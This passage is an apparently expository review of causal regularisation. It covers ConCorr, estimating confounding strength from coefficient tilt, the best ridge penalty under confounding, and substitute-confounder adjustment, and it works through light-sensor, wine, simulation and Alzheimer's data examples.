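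The result with 100 cells per environment is more favourable, particularly in the test environments with extreme errors. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this to the instability of least squares in small samples, which a moderate penalty can reduce. But they compare the method only with unpenalised least squares. Ridge regression also stabilises estimates in small samples and needs no environments, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the second environment rather than from simply having a penalty.

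### Finding causes in the light tunnel

The second study tests whether the method can identify causes, using the light tunnel from Goddard and Xiang's experiment. Researchers know the device's causal graph because they built it. The target is the infrared reading of one sensor. Of 17 candidate predictors, five are direct causes: the red, green and blue settings of the main lamp and the brightness of two small lights beside the sensor.

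The data cover 53 environments with different interventions and 1,000 rows each. Berarducci and colleagues treated each of the 1,378 possible pairs of environments as a separate training problem. They gave each predictor three terms to allow for curved relations, and counted it as a claimed cause if a joint test of its three coefficients was significant at the 5% level.

Five-fold cross-validation selected γ = 0 in 521 pairs, where the method is the same as least squares. These are the averages for the other 857 pairs:

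| | Least squares | With the selected γ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five causes found | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| Share of the twelve other predictors correctly left out | 64.1% | 68.1% |
| Share of claimed causes that were correct | 44.0% | 47.5% |

Like least squares, the method found about 3.2 of the five causes per pair, but it made about 3.8 false claims, compared with 4.3 for least squares. More than half of its claims were still wrong. If the fitted model were correct and the true coefficients of the other twelve predictors were zero, tests at the 5% level would produce only about 0.6 false claims per pair. The errors therefore probably come largely from a poor fit to the device's physics, or from standard errors that are too small.

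Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the improvement in leaving out non-causes, and 0.095 for the slight loss in finding causes. The first p-value is too small, because each environment appears in 52 of the 1,378 pairs, so the results are not independent.

The task also gives the method little to correct, because none of the predictors is an effect of the sensor reading. There is therefore no equivalent of the blood marker to distort the least-squares fit. With enough data and the right form of model, least squares would give weight only to the five direct causes. Predicting one of the lamp settings from the sensor readings would be a harder test in the same device, since many of the best predictors would then be effects of the target.

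## Estimating confounding from one distribution in a light-sensor experiment

The light tunnel provided data from 53 environments. An analyst with a single observational distribution has no others to compare it with, and must assume something about how the confounding arose. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing assumes independent mechanisms. Under the paper's random model, a hidden confounder distorts regression coefficients the same way a small sample does, so ridge and lasso regression can reduce both kinds of error. Cross-validation can give a suitable penalty λ for a small sample but not for a confounder, so Janzing chooses λ from an estimate of the confounding strength ζ.

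### Two errors with the same form

In the linear model Y = Xa + E, least squares on a few rows without a confounder returns

â = a + error from chance correlations.

With unlimited rows and a confounder, it returns

ã = a + error from confounding.

Both errors equal the inverse covariance matrix of X multiplied by the covariances between X and E. The first error uses the sample covariances, and the second uses the covariances of the distribution.

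Whether the two errors also have similar sizes and directions depends on the confounder. Janzing assumes a number ℓ of independent hidden sources Z, each with variance 1, that feed into both the predictors and E:

X = ZM, E = Zc

The weights in the matrix M and the vector c are random. The error from confounding is then

(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀc.

For the small sample, write R for the table of predictor values and e for the column of noise values. The error from chance correlations is

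(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀe.

The two formulas are the same, with the following parts in matching places.

| Few rows, no confounder | Unlimited rows and a confounder |
|---|---|
| n rows | ℓ hidden sources |
| predictor values in a row | weights of a source in the predictors |
| noise value in a row | weight of a source in E |
| a new sample | new weights, and so a new distribution |

It follows directly that the two errors have the same distribution if there are as many sources as rows, and M and c follow the same distributions as R and e (after centring and scaling). This is Janzing's first theorem. Ridge and lasso use only covariances, so they work equally well against either error.

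There is also a Bayesian argument for ridge. Suppose the entries of a are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance σ_a², and the entries of c are drawn the same way but with variance σ_c². Given the complete observational distribution, the most probable value of a is the ridge solution with λ = σ_c²/σ_a², a penalty that stays above zero no matter how many rows there are.

### Why cross-validation cannot choose the penalty

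Cross-validation works in a small sample because the held-out rows contain fresh noise. To do the same for confounding, we would have to hold out hidden sources, which nobody observes.

Holding out ordinary rows does not help, because they come from the same M and c as the training rows. With enough rows, λ = 0 gets the best score, as it did in the two-worlds example. The analyst would need new draws of M and c to expose the error, which means data from another distribution. Janzing points out that invariant prediction uses this kind of data.

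Information criteria such as AIC and BIC, which correct the training error with a formula instead of using held-out rows, don't help either. They would need the number of hidden sources, which is unknown, in place of the number of rows.

### How confounding tilts the coefficients

What remains is a trace that this kind of confounding leaves in the regression coefficients themselves. Two predictors are enough to show it. Let X₁ = 2Z₁ and X₂ = 0.5Z₂, so that their variances are 4 and 0.25, and let E = c₁Z₁ + c₂Z₂. The regression coefficients are

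ã₁ = a₁ + c₁/2, ã₂ = a₂ + 2c₂.

Because X₂ varies so little, it needs a large coefficient to account for a given change in Y. Equally strong confounding therefore adds four times as much to the coefficient of X₂ as to that of X₁. If a₁, a₂, c₁ and c₂ are independent draws with mean zero and variance 1, the squared coefficients have these averages:

| | X₁ (variance 4) | X₂ (variance 0.25) | Total | Share on X₂ |
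|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficients a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Error from confounding | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 94% |
| Regression coefficients ã | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 | 80% |

The causal coefficients are not systematically larger for either predictor, but the error is almost entirely in the coefficient of the low-variance one. When predictors are correlated, the same pattern holds along their principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the predictors. The average squared component of ã along a direction with variance s is σ_a² + σ_c²/s. This average is the same in every direction unless there is confounding, which makes it larger where s is small.

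The tilt is useful only when there are many predictors. With two, a causal vector pointing in a random direction has at least 80% of its squared length on X₂ about 30% of the time. With 30 predictors, half high-variance and half low-variance, it has at least 80% on the low-variance half about 0.5% of the time.

### From the tilt to a penalty

Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, turned the tilt into an estimate of confounding strength. With many predictors, they define it through squared lengths, where |b|² is the sum of the squared coefficients:

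ζ = |ã − a|² / (|a|² + |ã − a|²)

Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr (short for confounder correction), uses their estimate as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the predictors and its principal directions, each with its variance s.
2. Compute the least-squares coefficients and split them into components along these directions.
3. Find the ratio θ = σ_c²/σ_a² that makes the observed pattern of components most probable.
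4. Convert it to ζ = τθ/(1 + τθ), where τ is the average of 1/s over all directions.
5. Estimate the squared length of the causal coefficients as (1 − ζ)|ã|².
6. Increase λ until the squared length of the ridge or lasso coefficients equals this number.

Step 5 relies on the fact that two independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so that |ã|² is close to |a|² + |ã − a|². (In the published version, the listing of the algorithm asks for a square root in step 6. This must be a slip, because the accompanying text matches the lengths as described here.)

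In the two-predictor example, the average squares of ã are 1.25 and 5. Only θ = 1 gives this ratio, and τ is 2.125, so ζ is 0.68. The target squared length is (1 − 0.68) × 6.25 = 2, which is correct for a. Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient of a predictor with variance s by s/(s + λ), so it shrinks the coefficient of X₂ far more than that of X₁.

| | Share of X₁'s coefficient kept | Share of X₂'s coefficient kept | Average squared distance from a |
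|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100% | 100% | 4.25 |
| ConCorr, λ = 0.33 | 92% | 43% | 1.29 |
| Most probable a, λ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.00 |
| All coefficients zero | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

ConCorr removes most of the error. However, its penalty is weaker than the Bayesian one because the most probable vector is, on average, shorter than the vector a. Vankadara and colleagues later worked out how the best λ depends on ζ.

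None of this recovers a. Many different vectors have the right length, and ridge simply picks one that fits the observational data well.

### Simulations with 30 predictors

Janzing tested ConCorr on simulated data with 30 predictors, 30 hidden sources and 1,000 rows. Each run drew new values for the weights, the causal coefficients and the strength of the confounding, and added independent noise to Y. The error of a coefficient vector b was

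|b − a|² / (|b − a|² + |a|²),

which is 0 for the causal coefficients, 0.5 if all coefficients are zero, and equal to ζ for least squares with unlimited data. A run counted as a success if the error was at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the error of least squares. It counted as a failure if the error was 0.05 above either of them. Success is therefore impossible in runs with almost no confounding, where least squares is already nearly right.

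A second simulation had no confounding and only 50 rows, so that the errors came from overfitting.

| Method | Confounded, 1,000 rows: successes | Confounded, 1,000 rows: failures | Unconfounded, 50 rows: successes | Unconfounded, 50 rows: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCorr with ridge | 69% | 8% | 63% | 11% |
| ConCorr with lasso | 55% | 13% | 61% | 16% |
| Cross-validated ridge | 8% | 56% | 65% | 21% |
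| Cross-validated lasso | 15% | 54% | 72% | 15% |

The two ways of choosing λ do about equally well against overfitting, but cross-validation fails against confounding in more than half of the runs. With 1,000 rows, it selects a small penalty, so its estimate stays close to least squares. Whenever ζ exceeds 0.5, the least-squares estimate is further from *a* than a vector of zeros is.

The simulation behind these rates draws a and c at random in a way that matches ConCorr's assumptions. Janzing also made the comparison somewhat harder for cross-validation by raising the number of iterations in the search for λ. The software's default settings chose a stronger penalty than the true cross-validation optimum, and the extra iterations were meant to bring the penalty closer to it. When the data were both confounded and scarce, cross-validated lasso did about as well as ConCorr.

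The estimate of ζ is rough. In simulations with 10 to 100 predictors and 10,000 rows, Janzing and Schölkopf found that it was fairly good when the true value was near 0 or 1 and less reliable in between. They recommend relying on it more to detect confounding than to measure its strength. A significance test based on the same tilt usually detected confounding when ζ was above 0.6.

Overfitting also tilts the coefficients towards low-variance directions, so it can look like confounding. With ten predictors and no confounder, the test gave too many false alarms at 20, 100 and 1,000 rows, and its false-alarm rate was acceptable only at 10,000. By that standard, 1,000 rows are too few to measure confounding among 30 predictors. This matters less for ConCorr, which requires only an estimate of how far the fitted coefficients are from a, whatever the reason.

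### The light sensor

Few real data sets have a known strength of confounding, so Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) built a device in which they could control it, described in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*.

A webcam films a television and reduces each picture to 3 × 3 pixels, which are the nine predictors. A laptop displays these pixels as a square about 10 cm wide. The target is the brightness measured by a light sensor about 10 cm in front of the laptop screen. A random voltage controls two LEDs, one in front of the webcam and one in front of the sensor, so the voltage is a confounder. A towel over the sensor and the laptop screen keeps out daylight, which could otherwise be a second confounder.

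The researchers recorded the voltage, so they could include it in the regression and obtain the causal coefficients of the pixels, assuming the relation is linear. Leaving the voltage out gives ã, and the difference between the two sets of coefficients gives ζ. The estimation method uses only the pixels and the sensor readings.

They also built two extreme versions with 1,000 rows each. In one, the screen showed randomly chosen sections of a fixed image, so nothing could affect both the pixels and the sensor. In the other, they moved the sensor to a place where no light from the screen or the television could reach it, so only the LEDs linked its readings to the pixels.

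| Version | ζ from the recorded or known set-up | Estimate, 2017 method | Estimate, 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random image sections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor away from the screen | about 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

In further data sets with intermediate confounding, the estimates rose with the true values but were usually too low. In the second row of the table, the pixels have no effect on the sensor, but with an estimate of 0.77, ConCorr would still keep 23% of the squared length of ã.

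Janzing and Schölkopf give a likely reason for the low estimates. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, and every pixel raises the sensor reading. If two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, have variances 1.8 and 0.2. If both pixels also have a causal coefficient of 1, the vector a lies entirely along the sum, the high-variance direction, so it is not randomly oriented and hides part of the tilt that confounding produces. The same problem probably occurs in many other applications, because predictors are often positively correlated and often all affect the target in the same direction.

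Janzing ran ConCorr on twelve data sets from the device and compared it with cross-validation. Three had no error to correct. In the other nine, ConCorr never increased the error and clearly reduced it in three. In two of the nine, the error stayed at 1, but an improvement could hardly have shown up there, because when the true coefficients are all zero, any nonzero estimate has an error of exactly 1, however small the estimate is.

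### Wine without alcohol

The second real data set contains taste scores from 0 to 10 for red wines, and eleven measured properties such as acidity, sugar and alcohol. With all eleven as predictors, the 2018 method estimated ζ at 0. Janzing and Schölkopf find this plausible because the eleven properties include the most important ingredients.

Alcohol has the largest coefficient and is correlated with several other ingredients, so removing it from the data turns it into a hidden confounder. Removing it raised the estimate to 0.62. The estimate stayed at or near 0 when any other ingredient was removed, presumably because the others have much weaker effects on taste.

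For the data without alcohol, Janzing treated the coefficients from the full regression as the true ones. ConCorr had an error of 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso, while cross-validation had an error of about 0.8. Janzing also reports a confounding strength of about 0.8, citing the earlier work. This confounding strength probably comes from comparing the regressions with and without alcohol, since the estimate made without knowing the alcohol content is 0.62.

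An error of 0.35 is a clear improvement on both 0.8 and the 0.5 that a vector of zeros would give. But the comparison assumes that the full regression is causal, and part of the evidence for this is that the same method estimated no confounding. It also assumes that none of the other ten ingredients affects taste by changing the alcohol content. If one did, its causal coefficient would include that effect once alcohol is left out.

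Both real tests have a single hidden confounder, while the model behind ConCorr has at least as many sources as predictors. Janzing acknowledges that this seriously violates the model, but still calls the results "somehow positive".

### A bound on the causal risk

Janzing extends the parallel from linear regression to other kinds of model. In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound is tight if the model comes from a simple class, because a simple model cannot fit much noise. Janzing proves a similar bound for the step from statistical risk to causal risk:

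causal risk ≤ statistical risk + B · √(V · t · (k + 1) / ℓ)

Here ℓ is again the number of hidden sources, which may affect X in any way but add a random linear combination of themselves to Y. V is the variance they contribute to Y. B is an upper bound on the typical distance between any model in the class and the true causal function. k is the number of independent ways that models in the class can correlate with the sources, and for linear models it is at most the number of predictors. t can be any number above 1, and a larger t gives a looser bound that is more likely to hold.

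A simple model is unlikely to exploit a confounder made up of very many parts. If it does not, the model predicts almost as well under intervention as under observation. The confounder may still have a large effect on Y, but for a simple class of models this effect acts as noise.

The preprint gives the probability that the bound holds as e^{n(1−t+ln t)/2}, while the published version correctly gives it as 1 minus that expression. The proof shows that n here is k + 1, not the number of rows. For k = 10 and t = 3, the exponential is 0.007, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 99.3%, not the 0.7% given by the preprint's formula.

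Both versions also seem to omit a factor of 2 when they expand the squared error. For example, in the second of the two worlds with the same data, X has no effect on Y, and the predictor with slope 1 has a statistical risk of 1 and a causal risk of 3. The difference is 2, but Janzing's formula gives 1. The added term in the bound should therefore be twice as large.

With this correction, and with B = V = 1, k = 10 and t = 3, the causal risk exceeds the statistical risk by at most 0.36 if there are 1,000 hidden sources. With 20 sources the bound is 2.6, which is too loose to be useful. Nobody can observe ℓ, k or B in practice, so Janzing offers the bound as a qualitative insight.

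### Units and orientation

The estimate of ζ depends on the units of the predictors. If we rescale X₁ and X₂ in the earlier example so that both have variance 1, there is no longer a low-variance direction, and the tilt disappears. The true ζ also falls from 0.68 to 0.32, although the system itself hasn't changed. This is because, in the new units, the causal coefficients have average squares of 4 and 0.25, and the errors both have an average square of 1.

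Sometimes there is no natural choice of scale for the variables. The wine data mix quantities such as acidity and density, so the researchers scaled every ingredient to variance 1. In their 2017 simulations, Janzing and Schölkopf found that such scaling hardly affected performance over many runs but could change individual estimates considerably. They recommend avoiding it where possible and remaining sceptical of results that depend on it.

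A more basic difficulty is that confounding does not always tilt the coefficients towards low-variance directions. Let a single hidden cause Z affect both predictors and the target:

X₁ = Z + noise, X₂ = Z + noise, Y = Z

Z and the two independent noise terms each have variance 1. Neither predictor affects Y, so ζ is 1. The regression coefficient vector is (1/3, 1/3), which points in the direction of the sum of the predictors, where the variance is highest. The 2018 method would therefore estimate ζ at 0, and ConCorr would apply no penalty. The same happens with any number of predictors of this kind.

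The 2017 method was designed for a single confounder and includes a second parameter for how strongly the confounder drives the predictors. In principle the method covers the example, but in the simulations its estimates of that parameter were almost unrelated to the true value.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption of random orientation. Normally distributed data are always compatible with a system that has no confounding, as the two-worlds argument showed for one predictor. Janzing and Schölkopf's methods can only show that such a system is improbable, and that conclusion is only as reliable as their assumption about how a and the confounding arise.

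### A correction for many predictors

The estimate can be wrong even when the model is right, because it needs many predictors and many more rows than predictors. *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the case where the numbers of predictors d and rows n grow together, with d/n approaching a fixed fraction between 0 and 1.

The approach is sound for an analyst who knows the observational distribution exactly. As the number of predictors grows, the estimate of ζ approaches the true value, unless all principal directions have the same variance. This result applies only to ζ and not to the vector a. The assumption of independent mechanisms is not enough to recover a, because only summary quantities such as its length converge as the number of predictors grows.

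The method of Janzing and Schölkopf uses sample covariances instead, and Rendsburg and colleagues prove that its estimate generally does not approach the true ζ. Part of the error arises because sample covariance matrices underestimate the smallest variances, which makes the average of 1/s too large by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n). With 30 predictors and 1,000 rows, this factor is 1.03. With 50 rows it is 2.5, and a true ζ of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.71 even if the estimate of θ were perfect. The estimate of θ is generally wrong too, and its error has no simple formula.

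The corrected estimator multiplies the average of 1/s by 1 − d/n. It also calculates θ differently, using random matrix theory to infer the true variances from the sample. The resulting estimate provably approaches the true ζ under the same model, again provided that the variances differ between directions.

The correction may not improve ConCorr when there are few rows. It aims to remove the effect of overfitting from the estimate, but ConCorr benefits from a penalty that also covers overfitting. Using the corrected ζ in a small sample might therefore shrink the coefficients too little.

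### Checking the result

A NeurIPS reviewer of Janzing's paper objected that it gives practitioners no way to check how much confounding remains after regularisation. They can check a cross-validated model by its held-out error, but a single observational distribution provides no equivalent check for ConCorr. Janzing warns against using the results as an excuse to "blindly infer causal models by strong regularization", and asks readers not to repeat the main claim without its assumptions.

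Data from several environments allow a more direct measurement of confounding. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) proposes measures that do not require linear equations or randomly oriented coefficients. One of them compares a variable's distribution when a second variable is set to a value with its distribution when the second is observed at that value, then repeats the comparison with the roles swapped. If the two variables have no common cause, the distributions match in at least one direction. If they have a common cause, the distributions generally differ in both.

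In the example of Cheryl's bananas and migraines, observing either one raises the probability of the other from 26% to 65%, but setting either one leaves the other at 26%. Reddy and Balasubramanian measure the discrepancy between observing and setting in each direction, take the smaller of the two, and convert it to a scale from 0 to 1. This requires environments in which an intervention has changed one variable but not how the other responds to it, and the causal graph must be the same in all of them.

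## How strong the penalty should be in ridge regression with a confounder

An analyst who knew the confounding strength ζ would still have to convert it into a penalty λ. ConCorr sets λ by matching the length of the coefficient vector, which makes the penalty somewhat too weak. Vankadara and colleagues derived the λ that minimises the causal risk in a model simple enough to solve. Their solution also gives the difference between that λ and the one cross-validation is meant to find.

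### The model and its two risks

The model is Janzing's, in which hidden sources Z feed into both X and Y, with some noise added to Y:

X = ZM, Y = Xa + Zc + noise

Everything is normally distributed. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the predictors and v for the variance of Y that the observed predictors leave unexplained. For any coefficients b,

statistical risk = (b − ã)ᵀΣ(b − ã) + v

causal risk = (b − a)ᵀΣ(b − a) + (ã − a)ᵀΣ(ã − a) + v

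The causal risk has a middle term that no choice of b can remove. Observed predictors carry information about the hidden sources, and a model can use it to predict Y. An intervention destroys this information, so the part of Y that it explained becomes noise. (One formula in the main text of the paper subtracts this term from the noise variance, but the proof correctly adds it.)

### A confounding strength with a sign

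The earlier definition of ζ compares squared lengths, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Vankadara and colleagues define it as

ζ = (ã − a)·ã / |ã|²,

where the dot means multiplying matching coefficients and adding up the products. It follows that a·ã = (1 − ζ)|ã|², so (1 − ζ)ã is the multiple of ã that comes closest to a.

The two definitions agree if a and the error from confounding, ã − a, are at right angles, as they nearly are under independent mechanisms with many predictors. Both definitions give 0.5 if the two vectors have the same length. Otherwise the definitions can differ greatly, because the new ζ can be any number.

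Suppose each unit of a drug raises a patient's health score by 2. Confounding makes the drug look better than it is if healthier patients tend to get larger doses, and worse if sicker patients do.

| Causal coefficient a | Error from confounding | Regression coefficient ã | Signed ζ | ζ from squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | +1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
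| 2 | −3 | −1 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

The squared lengths give 0.20 both when confounding adds 1 to an effect of 2 and when it subtracts 1. An analyst should shrink the coefficient in the first case and enlarge it in the second, and only the signed ζ distinguishes them.

### The best penalty with plentiful data

The simplest case has uncorrelated predictors with variance 1 and so many rows that sampling error is negligible. Ridge regression then minimises |b − ã|² + v + λ|b|², which gives

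b = ã / (1 + λ).

Write k = 1/(1 + λ) for the share of ã that remains. Substituting b = kã into the two risks gives

statistical risk = |ã|²(k − 1)² + v

causal risk = |ã|²(k − (1 − ζ))² + terms without k

The statistical risk is lowest at k = 1, so the best statistical penalty is 0. The causal risk is lowest at k = 1 − ζ, so for ζ from 0 up to 1 the best causal penalty is

λ = ζ / (1 − ζ).

The next table assumes that |ã|² = 1 and that a and the error from confounding are at right angles. All distances are measured from a and squared.

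| ζ | Best causal λ | Share of ã kept | Distance of least squares | Distance at the best λ | Distance of all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

With plentiful data, cross-validation selects a λ near 0 in all three rows and so gives the least-squares distance. At ζ = 0.8, that is five times the distance under the best penalty, while setting every coefficient to zero, without using the data, does nearly as well as the best penalty. Knowing ζ helps most in the middle row, where ridge with the best penalty has half the distance of either least squares or all-zero coefficients.

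Held-out error is misleading here because it estimates the statistical risk. Moving from λ = 0 to the best causal penalty raises that risk by ζ²|ã|² and lowers the causal risk by the same amount.

The formula also agrees with the Bayesian penalty from Janzing's model, σ_c²/σ_a², which equals ζ/(1 − ζ) when all the variances are 1. ConCorr's rule multiplies ã by √(1 − ζ) instead of 1 − ζ, so even with the correct ζ it would give penalties of only 0.12, 0.41 and 1.24 in the three rows. At ζ = 0.8, the resulting distance is 0.22, slightly worse than setting all coefficients to zero. ConCorr also could not estimate ζ here because all directions have the same variance, which is the exception that Rendsburg and colleagues identified.

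### With fewer rows

In a smaller sample, even someone who only wants to predict needs a penalty against overfitting. Vankadara and colleagues let the number of predictors d and the number of rows n grow together at a fixed ratio. The best statistical penalty is then d/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio |ã|²/v. The best causal penalty has no short formula, but it is the solution of an equation that one can solve numerically. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 it gives these values:

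| ζ | Plentiful data | 10 rows per predictor | 2 rows per predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (also the best statistical penalty) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 2.07 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.69 | 7.86 |

Within a column, the observational distribution is the same in every row. Cross-validation therefore estimates the penalty in the top row, whatever the true ζ is. With ten observations per predictor, ζ = 0.8 and |ã|² = 1, the expected squared distance between the ridge estimate and a is 0.74 with that penalty and 0.17 with the best causal penalty.

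The penalty makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample, which helps prediction and causal learning equally because both use the same training data. It also pulls the average estimate away from ã, which always hurts prediction but can lower the causal risk by bringing the estimate closer to a.

When confounding is strong, unpenalised regression can do better with less data. With more predictors than rows, many coefficient vectors interpolate the data, meaning they fit every row exactly, and the shortest is usually chosen. With ten predictors for every row, this vector averages only a tenth of ã, so having few rows shrinks the coefficients as a penalty would. At ζ = 0.8 and the same signal-to-noise ratio, its expected squared distance from a is 0.37, compared with 0.80 for least squares on unlimited data. Setting all coefficients to zero is still better, at 0.20.

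### When more penalty is wrong

For uncorrelated predictors with equal variances, Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best causal penalty is larger than the best statistical one exactly when ζ is positive. The two are equal at ζ = 0. The causal penalty grows with ζ and becomes infinite once ζ reaches 1, so the best causal ridge predictor then has all coefficients at zero. This happens with the drug that looks harmful although it helps. Ridge regression can shrink ã = −1 toward zero but cannot make it positive, so zero is the closest it can get to a = 2.

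At negative ζ, the best causal penalty is smaller than the statistical one. In the drug example with a = 2 and ã = 1, ζ is −1 and the formula gives λ = −0.5, which doubles the coefficient and recovers a. In a finite sample, the benefit of enlarging the coefficients has to outweigh the extra sampling error. The best penalty is therefore zero or negative only if

−ζ · |ã|²/v ≥ (d/n) · max(1, d/n) / (1 − d/n)².

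At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, ζ must be −0.12 or lower with ten rows per predictor, and −2 or lower with two rows per predictor. When there are as many predictors as rows, no ζ is low enough. With twice as many predictors as rows and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, no positive penalty improves on interpolation if ζ is −0.4 or lower.

These results settle a conjecture in Janzing's paper, which recommended regularising causal models more strongly than good prediction requires. Under independent mechanisms with many predictors, ζ lies between 0 and 1, so the recommendation is right whenever there is confounding. It is wrong as a general rule because the linear model allows ζ to be negative. Janzing said only that the recommendation is "often" right and warned that other kinds of confounding might behave differently, so the counterexamples show the limits of the advice more than they contradict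 it.

The number of predictors affects how often ζ is negative, even if the mechanisms are independent. Suppose the coefficients in a and in the error from confounding are independent normal draws with the same variance. Then ζ is negative a quarter of the time with one predictor and about 0.5% of the time with ten.

An analyst therefore needs to know whether confounding works against the causal effect. If it works in the same direction, so that a·(ã − a) is positive, then ζ is between 0 and 1 and a stronger penalty helps even without independent mechanisms. But when doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, the dose depends on the condition that the drug treats, so independence is implausible. Confounding then works against the drug's effect, and a stronger penalty could make a useful drug look even less useful.

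### Correlated predictors

The formula λ = ζ/(1 − ζ) requires equal variances and no correlations. But for any covariance matrix, given plentiful data, the derivative of the causal risk with respect to λ is −2ζ|ã|² at λ = 0. A small enough penalty therefore lowers the causal risk if ζ is positive and raises it if ζ is negative.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives a more general theory, in which the test data can differ from the training data in the distribution of X, in the coefficients, or in both. An intervention that keeps the distribution of X and changes the coefficients from ã to a is a special case. In one of the paper's examples, neighbouring predictors have a correlation of 0.5, there are two rows per predictor and little noise, and the test coefficients are twice the training coefficients, which means ζ = −1.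 The best penalty is positive for new data from the training distribution but negative for the changed distribution.

Patil and colleagues also describe a case where the best penalty stays the same on average. In this case, only the distribution of X changes, and the coefficients are random with no preferred direction. Cross-validation on the old data then still estimates the right λ. They add that such coefficients are unrealistic. In their experiment with MNIST digits, the best penalty fell from 1.03 to 0 when they left the digits 3 and 4 out of the test images, and to −0.48 when they left out 2 as well.

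### Simulations with a shared hidden cause

Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, measured how badly cross-validation chooses penalties when a single strong confounder affects many predictors. Their simulated data had 400 rows and 80 predictors. One hidden variable affected Y and 30 of the predictors, and two others affected only predictors.

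They compared ordinary ridge with a two-part penalty, in which λ₀ applies equally to all directions and λ₁ applies only to the direction in which the confounder moves the predictors. To find this direction, they fitted a factor model to the predictors without using Y. A factor model explains correlations among many variables by a few hidden ones. The fitted model recovered the direction almost perfectly.

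They chose each penalty in two ways, by cross-validation on the prediction of Y and by minimising the true causal error, which is possible only in a simulation. The causal error is (b − a)ᵀΣ(b − a), the part of the causal risk that depends on b. These are the averages when the causal coefficients had a weight of 0.3 on the confounded direction and 0.7 on a direction at right angles to it:

| Method | Basis for choosing the penalty | Causal error |
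|---|---|---|
| Least squares | no penalty | 35.49 |
| Ridge | cross-validation | 35.43 |
| Two-part penalty | cross-validation | 35.39 |
| Ridge | true causal error | 2.25 |
| Two-part penalty | true causal error | 0.089 |

Cross-validation improved on least squares by less than 0.3%, even with the two-part penalty, which can shrink only the confounded direction. That direction also predicts Y well in held-out rows, so cross-validation keeps it. Cross-validation's causal error was about 16 times that of the best ridge penalty and about 400 times that of the best two-part penalty.

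A strong shared cause also creates a problem for ordinary ridge, because it makes the predictors vary most in the confounded direction, and ridge shrinks high-variance directions least. If one direction has variance 100 and another has variance 1, a penalty that halves the coefficient in the first leaves only about 1% of the coefficient in the second. Ridge can therefore remove this confounding only by also removing most of the causal effects in other directions. In Janzing's random model, confounding is strongest in the low-variance directions, which is why ridge works well there.

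A practitioner could not obtain the two low errors in the table, because they depend on knowing a. The experiment shows that a good penalty exists and that cross-validation does not find it, but Raykov and colleagues give no rule for finding it from observational data. The error of 0.089 may also make the method look better than it is. The error was 0.63 when the exact confounded direction replaced the estimated one, and they note that a slightly wrong direction can sometimes do better in a finite sample.

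### Adjusting for a substitute

The main proposal of Raykov and colleagues is to estimate a stand-in for the confounder and include it in the regression. Wang and Blei introduced this idea in 2019 as the "deconfounder". A hidden cause of many predictors makes them correlated. A factor model uses these correlations to estimate a score for each row, and the analyst adjusts for the score as if it were the confounder.

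If the factor model is too flexible, the score can nearly determine the predictors, so little variation remains from which to estimate their effects. A factor can also describe a single predictor instead of a shared cause. Raykov and colleagues therefore use priors that shrink most of the factor model's weights towards zero and favour factors shared by several predictors.

The test used simulated data with 220 rows and 200 predictors. The confounder affected 10% of the predictors, and a much stronger nuisance factor affected others. The task was to estimate the effects of two confounded predictors.

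| Adjustment | Mean squared error of the effects | Same, with a second confounder that affects one predictor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.701 | 5.418 |
| ordinary factor model | 0.241 | 1.314 |
| shrinkage prior (normal-gamma) | 0.017 | 1.345 |
| the true shared confounder | 0.012 | 1.346 |

In the middle column, the shrinkage prior does almost as well as the true confounder. The averages come from only three simulated sets of predictors, and the ordinary factor model's result varied widely among them. When the shared confounder had 1% or 2% of the nuisance factor's strength instead of 5%, no method recovered it. Another shrinkage prior failed even at 5%, with an error of 0.691.

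The last column shows the more serious limitation. A confounder that affects only one predictor leaves no correlations for the factor model to find, so even adjusting for the true shared confounder leaves a large error. We cannot tell from the predictors alone whether such a confounder exists. Instead of assuming that there are no hidden confounders, the method assumes that every hidden confounder affects several predictors, and it also needs assumptions about how Y depends on them.

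Raykov and colleagues also offer a more modest target, the effect of changing the predictors only at right angles to the confounded direction. This equals the full causal effect only if the predictors have no effect in the confounded direction.

In a test on real data, they compared the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, between diagnostic groups among 802 participants in an Alzheimer's disease study. They withheld measurements from spinal fluid and checked whether a substitute score could reproduce the result of adjusting for them. With only the common adjustments, such as age and education, the group differences were on average about 105 mm³ from that result. Also adjusting directly for a brain-scan measurement reduced the gap to 63 mm³, and the score from the normal-gamma prior reduced it to 25 mm³. However, adjusting for spinal-fluid measurements is a clinical benchmark, and nobody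 knows how close it comes to the causal effect.

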